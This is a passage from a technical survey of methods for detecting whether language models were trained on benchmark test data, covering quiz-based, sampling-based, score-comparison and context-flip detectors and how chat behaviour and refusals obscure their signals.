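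OpenAI's disclosures allow a partial check of the quiz's results for GPT-4. The quiz estimated 79% contamination for the GSM8K training split, nearly all of which was in the training data. It estimated 57% for HumanEval and 44% for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, while OpenAI had found overlaps of 25% and 21% by matching strings. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the higher estimates to contamination that string matching misses, arguing that their design avoids overestimates. False positives could equally explain the difference. OpenAI's method was too crude to show which explanation is right, and *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) reports further inconsistencies on harder benchmarks.

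### Picking the original by its style

The main objection to the quiz is that the original may read better. A writer usually picks the word that fits, and a synonym often fits slightly worse. In one IMDB review, a cartoon "ran at the same time as" some other programs, and in a perturbed version, it "broadcast concurrently with" them. Someone who had never read the review could guess which phrase a person wrote. If models can do the same, premise 3 fails, because a model could pick the original without having been exposed to it.

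Kappa does not correct for a preference for unaltered text. Its p_e comes from a quiz in which every option is perturbed, so it measures only how often the model picks each position. The paper's check on GPT-4's paraphrases doesn't help much either, because the three experts who rated paraphrases of 60 items did not rate how natural the wording was. By majority vote, they rated 95% of the paraphrases good at preserving meaning and all of them good at preserving sentence structure.

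The best evidence against style alone explaining the results comes from the uncontaminated quizzes. Those quizzes also mixed unaltered originals with synonym-swapped versions, but the models picked the original only 2% to 5% of the time. If style were enough, they should have scored much higher.

That reply covers two datasets and two models from 2023, and it depends on how strong the models' position bias was. In the AuTexTification quiz without originals, Llama 2 chose A or C in 98 of its 100 answers, so a mild preference for natural wording would have had little chance to show when the originals were in B or D. A model with weaker position bias might pick more clean originals. Also, neither model had written the paraphrases, whereas GPT-4, which scored highest on most of the public datasets, was judging paraphrases it had written itself.

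A better test gives the model a comparable quiz on text it can't have seen. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with two closed "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They used descriptions of 200 places, each giving coordinates, an address and nearby towns. They made three altered copies of each description by changing the fifth decimal digit of the coordinates and moving the nearby towns by 0.1 km. For the control quiz, they combined the coordinates and address of one place with the nearby towns of another, then altered these descriptions in the same way.

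OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked the first option in 97% of queries, so the team corrected for position bias by putting the original in each of the four positions and averaging the probabilities. GPT-6 Luna then favored the original for 47.2% of the published descriptions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but also for 47.2% of the control descriptions. The other model, Jev-1.14, favored 38.5% of the published originals and 31.0% of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance.

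If GPT-6 Luna's score had been compared only with guessing, it would have looked like evidence of contamination. Wongso and colleagues conclude that both models were responding to surface cues left by the alterations. The control is imperfect, though, because the coordinates and addresses in it had been published, so a model that had memorized the coordinates could have spotted them in both quizzes. Because the alterations were changes to numbers, the experiment also doesn't measure how much clumsy synonyms help a model pick out the original wording.

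Clumsy paraphrases are more likely in languages that the paraphrasing model handles badly. Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *MEGAVERSE*, used an earlier form of the quiz on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, with 100 items per language from each of five multilingual datasets. Each model wrote three perturbed versions of an item and then chose among those and the original. Four of the five datasets appeared highly contaminated, but the measured level within a dataset varied widely between languages. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that bad perturbations could be the cause.

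Poor paraphrasing can bias the quiz in either direction. Ungrammatical paraphrases raise the score of a model that has never seen the item, because the original stands out, while paraphrases that barely change the text lower the score of a model that has seen it, because there is little to recognize. The differences between languages in *MEGAVERSE* therefore can't be read as differences in exposure. Ahuja and colleagues also always put the original fourth because of GPT models' position bias, and they acknowledge that other models may have different biases. Golchin and Surdeanu's final version of the quiz, published in 2025, measures position bias separately for each model and dataset.

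### The same idea applied to books

Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, used a similar quiz to test whether models had trained on copyrighted books. They took about 34 passages from each of 165 books and had Claude 2.0 write three paraphrases of each passage. Given the book's title and author, the model has to pick the verbatim passage from the four, with no "none of these" option. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders to average out position bias, so 30 passages produce 720 answers. The book's score is the share of those answers that are correct.

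Duarte and colleagues improved on the Data Contamination Quiz mainly by adding a comparison group. They compared the score for a suspect book with scores for books published from 2023 onward, which the models could not have seen. If Claude's paraphrases always sounded artificial, those of the new books would too, so the comparison would largely cancel the effect on the score.

ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the right passage from suspect books 72% and 73% of the time. These figures are accuracy on the quiz questions, although the abstract describes them as accuracy in "detecting suspect books". Nobody outside the companies knows which of those books the models were trained on. A test on arXiv preprints has somewhat firmer ground truth, because developers commonly include older papers in training data. On that test, the AUC was 0.91 for Claude 2.1, but only 0.73 for Llama 2 70B and 0.74 for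 Mistral's open model Mixtral.

The comparison fails if paraphrases of old books are easier to spot than paraphrases of new ones. As a check, ten people took the quiz on passages from both groups. They were right 34% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and did better on the new books, whereas the models did better on the old ones. This is evidence against an obvious difference in paraphrase quality, but it can't rule out cues that affect models' answers but that people miss. Some of the ten were also not native speakers, which may have hurt their scores most on the older, more formal prose.

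Duarte and colleagues found that the results depend on which model writes the paraphrases. When ChatGPT wrote them instead of Claude 2.0, the AUC for Claude 2.1 fell from 0.95 to 0.88. A model may be slightly better at rejecting text written by itself or a closely related model. The same advantage could have raised GPT-4's scores in the Data Contamination Quiz, though an effect of this size wouldn't account for scores of 80% or 90%.

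A model may also recognize a passage from a popular book because reviews and forums quote it, even if the model never trained on the book itself. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, reduced this problem by applying DE-COP to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, including text behind a paywall. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, while GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff, had an AUC of about 0.5. If changes in English over time had made the older originals easy to spot, GPT-4o Mini should have benefited too. But a larger model may be better at noticing such changes, so the comparison weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

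### Guessing a hidden answer option

In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice benchmark questions with one wrong answer removed and asked them to fill it in. Because a question has countless possible wrong answers, an exact match suggests that the model memorized the original. On MMLU, ChatGPT matched the missing option exactly 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%.

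This tests recall, but the prompt gives the model much more information than the recitation tests do, and the model can sometimes infer the answer from it. If the visible options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", anyone can tell that the fourth is "False, True". Deng and colleagues filtered out questions whose options were strongly related, but a filter can only remove patterns that its designers thought of. When they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its exact-match rate rose to nearly 100%, which shows that the test responds to heavy contamination. To interpret the 57%, though, an auditor needs to know what a capable model would score on questions it had never seen, and the fine-tuning experiment didn't measure that.

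*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares newly generated problems with three existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed far fewer hidden options on the new problems. They still guessed some, and the paper suggests that patterns among the options make this possible. The lower rate on new problems fits contamination of the older benchmarks, but less predictable options would also lower it.

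The cut-off is another weak point. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) counts a model as contaminated if its guesses have an average ROUGE-L score above 0.4. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.67 on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size, scored 0.08. Both models were given the same questions, so predictable options alone can't explain the gap. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.41, so it counts as contaminated there too, by a margin of 0.01.

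## Inferring exposure from how outputs and scores vary

Training on a test item can change a model's behavior even if the model can neither recite the item nor recognize it. Its answers may barely vary from one attempt to the next, or it may score better on the item than on similar new ones. Tests based on these side effects don't require special questions about the model's memory. But a model that is simply good at a task often behaves the same way, so these tests depend heavily on premise 3.

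### Answers that barely vary

Language models normally choose each token at random, favoring more likely tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, and higher values make other tokens more common. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that training on an item concentrates the probability on one answer, so that even random samples look alike.

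Their method, CDD, takes one answer s₀ at temperature 0 and n = 50 answers s₁ to s₅₀ at temperature 0.8. It then computes the share of the 50 that lie close to s₀:

Peak = (number of samples sᵢ with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α · l) / n

ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. The length of the longest sample, capped at 100 tokens, is l, and α is 0.05, so when l is 100, a sample counts as close if it is at most five edits away. CDD flags the item if the peak is above a threshold ξ of 0.01. One close sample in 50 gives a peak of 0.02, which is enough to flag the item.

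CDD compares the samples with s₀ rather than with the benchmark's own answer, so it can also detect a model that trained on a different solution to the same problem.

Dong and colleagues support the idea with a calculation. If a model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.95 on average, the chance that a second sample repeats the same 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But CDD draws 50 samples, so the chance that at least one repeats s₀ exactly is about 26%. At 0.99 per token, each sample has a 37% chance of repeating it. A strong model could easily be that sure of a routine solution it had never seen.

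The evaluation of CDD used four open models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on HumanEval or GSM8K with up to 20 passes over the test items. CDD correctly classified 72% of the programming cases and 71% of the mathematics cases, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.85. The best AUCs among the other detectors tested were 0.57 and 0.70.

The CDD paper also applies the method to ChatGPT, with a stricter rule that more than a fifth of the samples must match s₀ exactly. For a late-2023 version, CDD flagged 41% of HumanEval and none of 90 easy Codeforces contest problems that were too new for the model to have seen. But the new problems were much harder for ChatGPT, which solved only 8% of them, compared with 72% of HumanEval. A model is unlikely to give the same answer repeatedly to a problem it can't solve, so this comparison doesn't show whether CDD would wrongly flag new problems that the model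 can solve easily. Translating HumanEval into other languages and changing the function names cut the flagged share to 11%, but ChatGPT also solved fewer of these versions (47%).

Dong and colleagues also use the samples to correct inflated scores. They discard duplicates and every sample within two edits of s₀, then grade the rest. For a model that had trained on the test items 20 times, this cut the share of correct answers from 93% to 31%, compared with 22% before that training. But the correction also discards a skilled model's most confident answers. The clean model lost only one point, but most of its answers were already wrong.

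### Short answers always agree

CDD does not work on classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels. In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 100 MMLU test questions and held out another 100. They cut each answer to one character, the letter of the chosen option. CDD flagged all 200 questions as contaminated, both for this model and for a control model trained on neither set.

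Yax and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence, since a model that knows the answer will keep giving the same letter. But at these thresholds, CDD would also flag a model that didn't know the answer. With one-character answers, α · l is 0.05, so answers count as "close" only if they are identical. If the model always prints one of four letters, its most likely letter has a probability of at least 25%. The chance that none of 50 samples matches that letter is then at most 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million.

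Raising the threshold would not fix the test, because the test would then separate questions the model answers with high confidence from the rest. Yax and colleagues give the example of asking for the next character in 178178 repeated several times. Most models will continue the pattern with near certainty, although this exact question is very unlikely to be in their training data.

Longer answers help only somewhat. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the same team let the model write up to 100 tokens. CDD flagged 93% to 97% of the items the model had trained on, depending on the training settings. The team's accuracy figures imply that it also flagged 45% to 69% of the held-out items.

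CDD can also miss heavy contamination. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on known test items and chose the threshold that gave CDD its best result. In one test, the training data held ten copies of each GSM8K item. When Sela trained only a small add-on, about 0.2% of the size of the 410-million-parameter model, CDD was right 51% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple gray-box test of token probabilities. When Sela trained all the model's weights instead, CDD's accuracy rose to 96%. But with one copy of each item, which the model trained on three times, CDD's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% for every dataset and training method.

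Training had therefore changed the probabilities without making one answer dominant, so premise 2 failed. Larger models memorize more easily, so testing on small ones probably makes CDD look worse than it would on a current model. In one example with a 7-billion-parameter model, Dong and colleagues found that exact repeats became more than 20 times as common after a single exposure.

### Scores on comparable items

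An auditor can also compare the model's score on the benchmark with its score on paraphrased or newly written items. If the model does much better on the originals, its benchmark score is probably inflated, and the gap estimates by how much. But the gap is weak evidence of inflation if the new items are harder. Paraphrases may be clumsy or ambiguous, and newly written questions are rarely exactly as difficult as the originals.

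Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to correct for difficulty. They run 20 reference models and a random guesser on both the benchmark and the comparison set. They match the two lists of scores by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. H converts a score on the comparison set into the score one would expect on the benchmark. The estimated inflation for a suspect model M is then

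δ = (M's benchmark score) − H(M's comparison score).

In the ConStat paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the comparison set, a raw gap of 12 points. But the curve gives an expected benchmark score of only 37% for a model that scores 60% on the comparison set, so the estimated inflation is 72 − 37 = 35 points. To test whether chance could explain such a result, ConStat resamples both the items and the reference models many times and recomputes δ each time.

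The comparison set can contain reworded items, new items in the same style or a different benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the first two kinds. They then fine-tuned two models on benchmark items or rewordings of them, which produced 61 usable contaminated models. With new items as the comparison, ConStat flagged 60 of the 61. With reworded items, it flagged 41 of the 46 that had trained on the original wording. The team trained on only half of each benchmark and used the other half to measure how much contamination had inflated scores. ConStat's estimates correlated closely with the measured inflation (r² = 0.94). Because all 61 models were contaminated, these results don't measure the false positive rate.

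Some support also comes from outside controlled experiments. ConStat estimated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, was inflated by 3.6 points, and Meta had itself reported contamination on that benchmark.

ConStat allows the two sets to differ in difficulty, but the difference must affect the suspect model in the same way as the reference models. Otherwise its estimate can be misleading, as happened with Microsoft's small Phi-2 model. With MathQA as the comparison set, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score of 59% was inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the format was the cause. On GSM8K, a model can write out its reasoning before answering, but on MathQA it had to choose an option immediately, which hurts a small model trained mainly to reason. They found no significant inflation for Phi-2 when the comparison set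 was new problems in the style of GSM8K.

If the reference models are contaminated themselves, their benchmark scores raise the curve H, so the suspect model's score has to be even more inflated to stand out. ConStat can't detect inflation that all the models share equally. New items written by GPT-4 are also likely to be easier for GPT-4, which makes the test unreliable for that model.

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that doesn't generalize, whatever its cause. Under this definition, the Hubble models that did worse on WinoGrande items they had trained on would not count as contaminated, but a model that never saw a test item could. Three top models on a public leaderboard showed inflation of more than 10 points on several benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that selection could explain it. Developers had submitted thousands of models, often tuned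 using their benchmark scores, and the highest scorer among that many will look better than it is even without exposure.

A related method, *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024), compares confidence instead of accuracy. One model paraphrases each question. The suspect model answers both versions and judges whether each answer is correct, and its probability of "Yes" serves as the confidence score. A paired t-test then checks whether confidence is higher on the originals. PaCoST needs token probabilities, so it is a gray-box method. It also assumes that the paraphrases are no harder to answer. With enough items, even a tiny difference in difficulty becomes statistically significant. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, an average difference of one point over 400 items is enough. PaCoST raised no false alarm on 400 clean questions with two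 models, but it flagged almost every public model and benchmark the researchers tried.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Most developers announce a cutoff date for a model's training data. If accuracy drops sharply on problems published after that date, the model may have trained on the earlier ones. The simplest version of this comparison assumes the problems did not get harder over time.

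Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used a better version of this method. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a September 2021 cutoff, problems from Codeforces and from the mathematical puzzle site Project Euler. They counted how often each problem's name or ID appeared in public code on GitHub, and used a regression to separate the effect of this count from that of the problem's difficulty rating. The models did better on problems that appeared more often, but only if the problems predated the cutoff.

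Harder problems could explain a drop in scores after September 2021, but not why popularity would matter only before that date. However, newer problems had had less time to spread on GitHub, so their popularity varied less and any link between popularity and scores would have been harder to detect.

Another approach is to compare programming languages. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's pass rate in Java was 52.0% on tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala, the rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the rate was low throughout and did not fall. If the later tasks were simply harder, one would expect a drop in all four languages, although low scores have less room to fall.

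The lack of a drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff is poor evidence that a benchmark is clean. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics preprints. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 papers in the same collection, three of the models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs, but with about 2,000 blanks, differences that small could be due to chance. Three other models showed a clearer drop, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on fill-in-the-blank questions from an older collection, where previous research had found no drop on generated questions.

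Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with dated problems, and the known drop in scores disappeared. They conclude that rewriting can hide the effect of exposure. But nobody outside the companies knows which of the papers the models trained on. Exposure also can't explain the 2.2-point rise on papers the model hasn't seen, so ordinary differences between older and newer questions can evidently move scores by about as much as some of the drops.

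### How related text changes the next token

Putting a few examples from a dataset in front of another passage from it improves a model's predictions if the model has never seen the dataset, because the model can pick up the format and vocabulary from them. The examples add little if the model trained on the dataset, and may pull its predictions away from wording it memorized.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) bases the gray-box detector CoDeC on this difference. CoDeC measures the probability the model assigns to each item, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The dataset's score is the share of items that become less probable. Across open models with known training data, these scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, and about 100 items were enough for a stable score.

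A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU questions, the score also became high for MMLU questions they had left out. CoDeC therefore measures familiarity with a kind of text more than exposure to particular items. This probably explains why it flagged all 16 held-out cases in the comparison by Zarzecki and colleagues, where the held-out text came from the same sources as the training text.

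Lau and colleagues use the same effect with black-box access. They give the model the true text of a document up to some position and ask for the next token. They then repeat the request with excerpts from three similar documents in front. A "flip" is a position where the extra context changes the result. It helps if a wrong token becomes right, and hurts if a right token becomes wrong. The score is the share of flips that hurt:

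S = (flips that hurt) / (flips that hurt + flips that help)

They illustrate this with two patents and the small model Pythia-410M. The first, about testing semiconductors, was in the model's training data. The context hurt at 11 positions and helped at 2, so S = 11/13, or 0.85. The second, about an antenna package, dates from 2025, long after the model was trained. The context hurt at 1 position and helped at 10, so S = 1/11, or 0.09.

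Most positions don't flip, so testing all of them wastes queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document where the next token and the words just before it also appear together in the added excerpts. Each position takes two queries, so an audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. Choosing positions at random takes about three times as many to reach the same accuracy.

The score partly measures how predictable the text is. The context can hurt a prediction only where the model was right without it, and can help only where the model was wrong. Suppose the context flips a tenth of all predictions, right and wrong alike. If the model was right at 80 of 100 positions, 8 flips will hurt and 2 will help, so S = 0.8. If it was right at only 40, S = 0.4. Predictable text could therefore be mistaken for text the model saw in training.

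Lau and colleagues also scored datasets by the model's plain accuracy at the same kind of positions, with the same number of queries, to check whether the context adds anything. On base models, accuracy alone had a dataset-level AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.952 for the flip score. The context therefore helps substantially on base models, though accuracy did better on models that the team had fine-tuned on the test datasets.

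### Results on open models

The main test used 11 open base models (models without post-training) with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The seen datasets were parts of the models' published training corpora, and the unseen ones were too recent to be in them. Lau and colleagues compared their method with CoDeC and three black-box detectors. One measures how far the model can continue a passage word for word. The other two, SimMIA and SA-MIA, use sampled text to estimate the probability the model assigns to a passage.

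| Method | AUC for whole datasets | AUC for single documents | Seen datasets caught | Unseen datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip score (black-box) | 0.952 | 0.780 | 116 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| CoDeC (gray-box) | 0.961 | 0.856 | 110 of 129 | 9 of 179 |
| Word-for-word continuation (black-box) | 0.732 | 0.542 | 51 of 129 | 8 of 168 |
| SimMIA (black-box) | 0.674 | 0.558 | 16 of 129 | 11 of 179 |
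| SA-MIA (black-box) | 0.562 | 0.547 | 35 of 129 | 10 of 168 |

For the last two columns, they set each model's cut-off using only the other models' unseen datasets, allowing at most 5% of those datasets to be falsely flagged. This is a fair imitation of a real audit, in which the auditor has no clean data with a known score for the suspect model. The results are also good evidence for premise 4, at least among models of this kind.

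The flip score works far better on datasets than on single documents because one document provides little evidence. In the team's fine-tuning experiment, only two to four of the 16 positions flipped in a typical document. The context hurt in 20.4% of flips on seen text and 7.4% on unseen text. With three flips per document, about half of the seen documents and 79% of the unseen ones would have no harmful flips and so would look the same.

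A hundred documents would give 300 flips, of which about 61 would be expected to be harmful for a seen dataset and 22 for an unseen one. Chance would typically shift these counts by about 7 and 5, so they would almost never overlap. Pooling works because the difference between the averages stays the same as documents are added, while the random error in each average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents.

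Pooling can't remove an error that all the documents share. Six of the nine false flags came from the dataset of 2025 patents, the source of the unseen patent in the example above. Patents are full of stock phrases, and nine of the 11 models had trained on a corpus with many older patents. Adding more new patents would only make such a false flag look more certain.

Partial leaks remain hard to detect, as the formula from Shihab and colleagues predicts. If the model had trained on only 10 of the 100 documents, the expected number of harmful flips would rise from 22 to about 26, which is within the random variation. The seen datasets in this test were large bodies of text, such as Wikipedia articles and GitHub code, that the models had trained on in bulk. Most benchmarks are far smaller, so exposure to them would probably be harder to detect.

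The method also needs a model that continues the text it receives. Chat models often reply to the text instead, and Lau and colleagues got no usable scores for the two Claude models they tried.

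## How refusals, filters and chat training hide the signal

Auditors usually have to test language models as chat assistants, the form in which most people use them. When a chat model shows no sign of a test item, it may hold no trace of the item, or something may have kept the trace out of the reply. In the second case, premise 2 has failed, and reporting the benchmark as clean is a false negative. The table lists four causes of a missing signal.

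| Cause | What sets it off | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A request that sounds like copying protected text | An apology, often with an offer to summarize |
| Output filter | A reply that matches protected text | A reply that breaks off, or a stock message |
| Assistant habit | The chat format | A comment on the passage instead of its next words |
| Restricted interface | The provider's choice of features | No way to send the query |

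Trained refusals and output filters are easy to confuse. A model learns during post-training to refuse certain requests, so it can refuse before producing any of the requested text. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's output. If a filter blocks only close copies, a blocked reply suggests that the model had begun to write one, which would be evidence of memorization. A refusal provides no such evidence. Outsiders rarely know which one they have encountered, and researchers often call both "filters". Neither removes memorized text from the model.

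### Refusals by GPT-4 and GPT-4o

When Golchin and Surdeanu asked GPT-4 for the first items of 14 dataset splits, the results were "suspicious" for all 14, and they suspected a copyright filter was the cause. Their human judges, who used GPT-4's completions of partial items instead, considered seven of the splits contaminated and seven clean, so a test that gives the same result for all 14 can't distinguish the two groups. Counting every "suspicious" result as contaminated, or every one as clean, would match the judges on only seven splits, although the paper reports nine matches.

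The filter explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers used the chat interface and a July 2023 version of GPT-4 to ask for the first items, but they used OpenAI's API and a June version to collect the completions. The completion prompts also contained part of each item. Any of these differences could have affected the results. GPT-4's response must also have contained more than a flat refusal, because a refusal has no features of the dataset and should have counted as "clean" under the rule of Sainz and colleagues.

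The quiz paper by Golchin and Surdeanu gives a clearer example. They gave two versions of GPT-4 the same opening of an IMDB review of the cartoon *Bromwell High* and asked for the rest as it appeared in the dataset. The June 2023 version reproduced it exactly. The November 2023 version declined to continue the text "as it is copyrighted material" and offered a summary. An auditor who tried only the later version would have found no sign of contamination. This is only one example, though. The paper says the later version "often" declines such requests, but it gives no rate.

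Newer models behave similarly. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on passages from preprints and Wikipedia. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini refused a prompt that asked for verbatim text and offered a summary instead, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to answer. This paper also doesn't report a refusal rate, or whether the refusals covered both kinds of text. If they did, the wording of the request probably mattered more than the legal status of the text, because Wikipedia's license allows copying.

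A copyright refusal does not by itself show that a model was trained on the text. The prompt for the *Bromwell High* review named the IMDB dataset and asked for the review's exact wording, so a model could refuse it as a request to copy published text without having been trained on any of the reviews.

The strength of a refusal as evidence of contamination depends on how much more often a model refuses when it has trained on the text. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for items it has seen and 80% of requests for items it hasn't. If an auditor initially puts the probability of contamination at 50%, a refusal raises it only to 53%. If the two refusal rates are equal, it stays at 50%. An auditor could compare the rates by making the same request about a dataset published after the model's release. The *Bromwell High* example has no such control, so the refusal is not evidence for or against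 contamination.

### How to count refused items

Refusals also cause a problem when an auditor turns the replies into a percentage. Suppose an auditor asks a model to complete 100 test items. It refuses 60 and answers 40, and none of the answers matches the original.

The auditor might report that the model can reproduce 0% of the items, but the test says nothing about the 60 refused ones. Without the refusals, the model might have reproduced none of them or all of them, so the reproducible share lies somewhere between 0 and 60%. For n items, r refusals and k copies, the limits are

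k/n ≤ reproducible share ≤ (k + r)/n.

Only an assumption about the refused items can narrow this range. Dividing by the 40 answers assumes that the model would have copied the other 60 items at the same rate. If so, finding no copies in 40 answers would put the true rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence. But a model might refuse most often when a passage is famous, and it is also most likely to have memorized famous passages because they appear so often on the web.

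Refusals also distort comparisons between models. A second model that refuses nothing and reproduces 10 of the 100 items looks more contaminated than the first, even though its 10% falls within the first model's range of 0 to 60%. Contamination could also seem to disappear when a company updates a model, even if the update changed only how often the model refuses.

Missing answers have affected at least one audit. When Janicki and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the four-option DE-COP quiz, about 20% of its answers came back empty, mostly for different questions in each run. They left Llama's results out of their main comparison and reported them in an appendix, counting every empty answer as wrong. Scored this way, Llama was right for 54% of the preprints it had probably seen and 43% of those it hadn't.

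If a fifth of the answers in each group were empty, the real figures could be from 54% to 74% and from 43% to 63%. These ranges overlap, so Llama might have scored higher on the unseen preprints. That would be surprising, since the empty answers changed from run to run and so probably had little to do with particular passages. But counting them as wrong lowers both scores regardless of what the model has memorized.

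### Replying to a passage instead of continuing it

A chat model can hide traces of contamination even when it doesn't refuse a request. A base model continues an unfinished passage, but a chat model normally receives the passage inside a template that marks it as the user's message and then marks the start of the assistant's reply. The most likely next word is then the first word of an answer, regardless of how the original passage continues.

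Lau and colleagues measured this effect on text from five datasets. They supplied the text in plain form, as an assistant prefill, or in a chat template, and checked how highly a model ranked the true next token in each case.

| Format | True token ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 20 | In the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 74.1% | 83.6% | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Assistant prefill | 72.6% | 83.3% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
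| Chat template | 1.6% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 34.9% |

Prefill changed very little because the model still continues the passage. With the chat template, the true token was outside the top 1,000 at about two-thirds of positions, so asking the same question many times would rarely produce it.

Lau and colleagues suggest that a chat model in effect mixes several modes of writing, such as continuing a document and answering a user. If z is the mode and χ is the prompt format, then

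p(next token | text, χ) = Σ_z p(z | χ) · p_z(next token | text).

Suppose the chat template gives the continuing mode a weight of only 2%, and the answering mode almost never produces the true token. A memorized word with a probability of 0.95 in the continuing mode has an overall probability of 0.019. A word the model guesses with a probability of 0.6 in that mode has an overall probability of 0.012. The memorized word is still more probable, but a black-box tester sees the first word of an answer in both cases. The measurements fit this explanation, though Lau and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis.

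This is a serious problem for their context-flip score, which compares how often added context spoils a correct prediction with how often it fixes a wrong one. An audit of 100 documents covers up to 1,600 positions. If the model is right at only 1.6% of them, the whole audit has about 26 correct predictions that the context could spoil.

### The audits of two Claude models

Lau and colleagues used prefill, which should have avoided this problem, for every query to Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both models still mostly answered as assistants. Without added context, 92.9% of Opus's replies and 93.8% of Sonnet's were in the assistant's voice. Opus produced the true next token at 0.5% of positions and Sonnet at 1.2%, about as rarely as in the chat-template test.

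Claude's habit of replying as an assistant instead of continuing the text also created false signals. If added context happens to switch Claude from continuing the text to commenting on it, a correct prediction becomes wrong, which the method counts as a sign of contamination. The opposite switch counts as a sign of clean data. Among predictions that flipped between correct and wrong, the wrong reply was in the assistant's voice 90% of the time for Opus and 95% for Sonnet.

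Chat behavior can produce scores that look convincing. On biomedical papers from PubMed Central, Opus scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 suggests contamination, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1. All 19 of the harmful flips came from replies in which Opus had reformatted the text or answered as an assistant. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so this systematic error doesn't widen it.

On Wikipedia text, Claude Opus scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 0.11, but it is hard to believe that only Opus had trained on Wikipedia. Sonnet scored low because its replies broke down when it had no context. Opus also scored a perfect 1 on MATH-500, based on three flips in a single document. Lau and colleagues discarded both models' scores.

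They could do so because they had read the replies. An auditor who recorded only whether each token was right would have had no obvious reason to distrust the results.

### What a restricted interface costs

Losing prefill is probably the most damaging restriction for tests that rely on continuing a text. If a provider withdraws it, the auditor has to use the chat template. In the test by Lau and colleagues, that change reduced the share of correct next tokens from 72.6% to 1.6%. The auditor can still ask the model to continue the passage, but the model may refuse.

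Withholding token probabilities weakens detection less. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned 14 small open models on randomly chosen datasets, then tried to tell these apart from datasets they had left out. CoDeC, which uses token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.858 for the flip score, which uses only text. The black-box method is noticeably worse, but it still works when the model continues the text.

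Being unable to set the temperature to 0 matters even less. Moonshot AI's interface for Kimi K2.6 required Lau and colleagues to use a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness to every reply. In their test of six open models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the AUC for separating seen from unseen text only from 0.811 to 0.771.

Even with a usable interface, the results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models were inconclusive. Text that these models had probably been trained on scored about the same as text from 2026. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong models already predict familiar prose so well that added context changes few of their predictions. The companies also hadn't published training cutoffs for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those two models may have been trained on some of the 2026 text.

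### Signals that get past a refusal

Auditors can sometimes learn more by asking a question whose answer contains no protected text, as the Data Contamination Quiz does. When Golchin and Surdeanu turned the *Bromwell High* review into a quiz question, both versions of GPT-4 chose the right letter, including the one that had refused to recite the review.

This suggests that the November version still had the wording in memory, but the evidence is weak because a random guess on a single five-option question would be right one time in five. The researchers had measured the June version's position bias on other IMDB reviews, and it never chose option C when the original was absent, which makes its correct answer, C, somewhat more convincing. They report no such measurement for the November version, the one in question here.

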